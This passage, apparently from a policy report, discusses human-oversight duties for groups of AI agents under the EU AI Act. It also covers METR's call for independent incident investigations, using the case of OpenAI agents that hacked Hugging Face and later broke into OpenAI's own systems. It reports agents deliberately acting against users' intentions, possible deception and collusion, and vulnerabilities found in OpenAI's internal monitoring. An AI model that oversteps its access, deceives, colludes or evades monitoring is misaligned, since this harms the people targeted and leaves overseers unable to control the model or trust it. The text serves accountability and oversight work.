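The overseer must also understand the system's abilities and limits, which for a group means more than knowing those of each agent. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. The professional testers refused few of the commands Anthropic planted, so awareness may not help much.

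A company can therefore meet the duty if effective oversight means that trained people set limits, watch for warning signs and can stop the agents in time, but not if it means that someone has to follow the agents' decisions as they make them. The article supports the looser reading, because it calls for measures proportionate to the risks and the system's autonomy. *Regulating AI Agents* nevertheless describes the article's approach as poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

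Under the looser reading, a company can easily claim compliance without real oversight. A regulator could ask the company to plant errors that span several agents and report how many its overseers catch in time. If they catch very few, the company could slow the agents down, use fewer of them or require a person to decide the important cases independently.

Accountability also depends on what counts as "the system". If a provider assesses the reading agent and the ranking agent separately, both may pass without anyone assessing the 200 agents together. The Act can treat a company that substantially changes a high-risk system as its provider, which might make the company that assembled the group responsible for assessing it as a whole. But a group that forms when agents from different companies interact has no obvious provider.

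### Who gets to investigate

After a serious failure, the company that ran the agents usually has the best evidence and the strongest reason to present it favourably. On 28 July METR called for companies to record incidents systematically and for independent researchers to lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. In May it had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises what METR thinks such an investigation should establish.

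METR would want an investigation to establish which models took part, under what safeguards, how their reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or colluded. METR would also ask whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. The investigation would also cover why the incident happened, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the company's remedies address that cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could publish basic facts sooner.

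The investigation of the Hugging Face attack that METR and Redwood staff carried out soon afterwards got some of the access METR had asked for:

| METR's request | What the investigators got in the July case |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | They could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the attacking agents |
| See complete transcripts | They received more than a thousand unredacted ones, after returning twice for more data |
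| Interview staff | OpenAI staff answered their questions |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Earlier incidents from training were outside the scope |

For a deeper investigation, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This would give the strongest evidence about causes, but it requires retraining a model, and the investigators had six days.

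The main objection is that OpenAI set the terms and could remove confidential information from the report. OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues say they mostly kept to that period, and that the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's planned remedies were out of scope. OpenAI also decides whether to invite them back, which gives any investigator in their position a reason to be careful about what they publish. In a letter published by Capitol Releases (2026), a US senator has since asked OpenAI whether it restricted the investigators' access to information.

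The investigators had some protection against this. They could publicly describe the terms and say whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They wrote that it had not, apart from cases noted in the text. Their conclusions about the agents' motives also differed from OpenAI's, which suggests that the company didn't control the result. They praised OpenAI for bringing them in early and called the exercise an excellent precedent. But their statement covers only what they saw, and readers can't judge what lay outside the agreed scope.

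More time seems to help outside testers. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. This kind of access still depends on the company's consent.

Two experts quoted by Common Dreams argue that the United States needs a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony, because no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate incidents like the Hugging Face breach. They compare the breach with plane crashes, which the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. The board determines the probable cause of a crash but doesn't decide who is liable, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. That separation makes it easier for people to explain what went wrong, and courts can decide liability afterwards.

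A new body would need people who understand these systems, and many of them work for the companies it would investigate. The experts suggest partnerships with groups such as METR, which would have a stronger position if the government, rather than the company, set the scope. But even a body with legal powers can't investigate an incident until it learns of it. Investigators couldn't have asked for the Medicare records in June or July, because OpenAI didn't discover the breach until August and then waited until September to report it.
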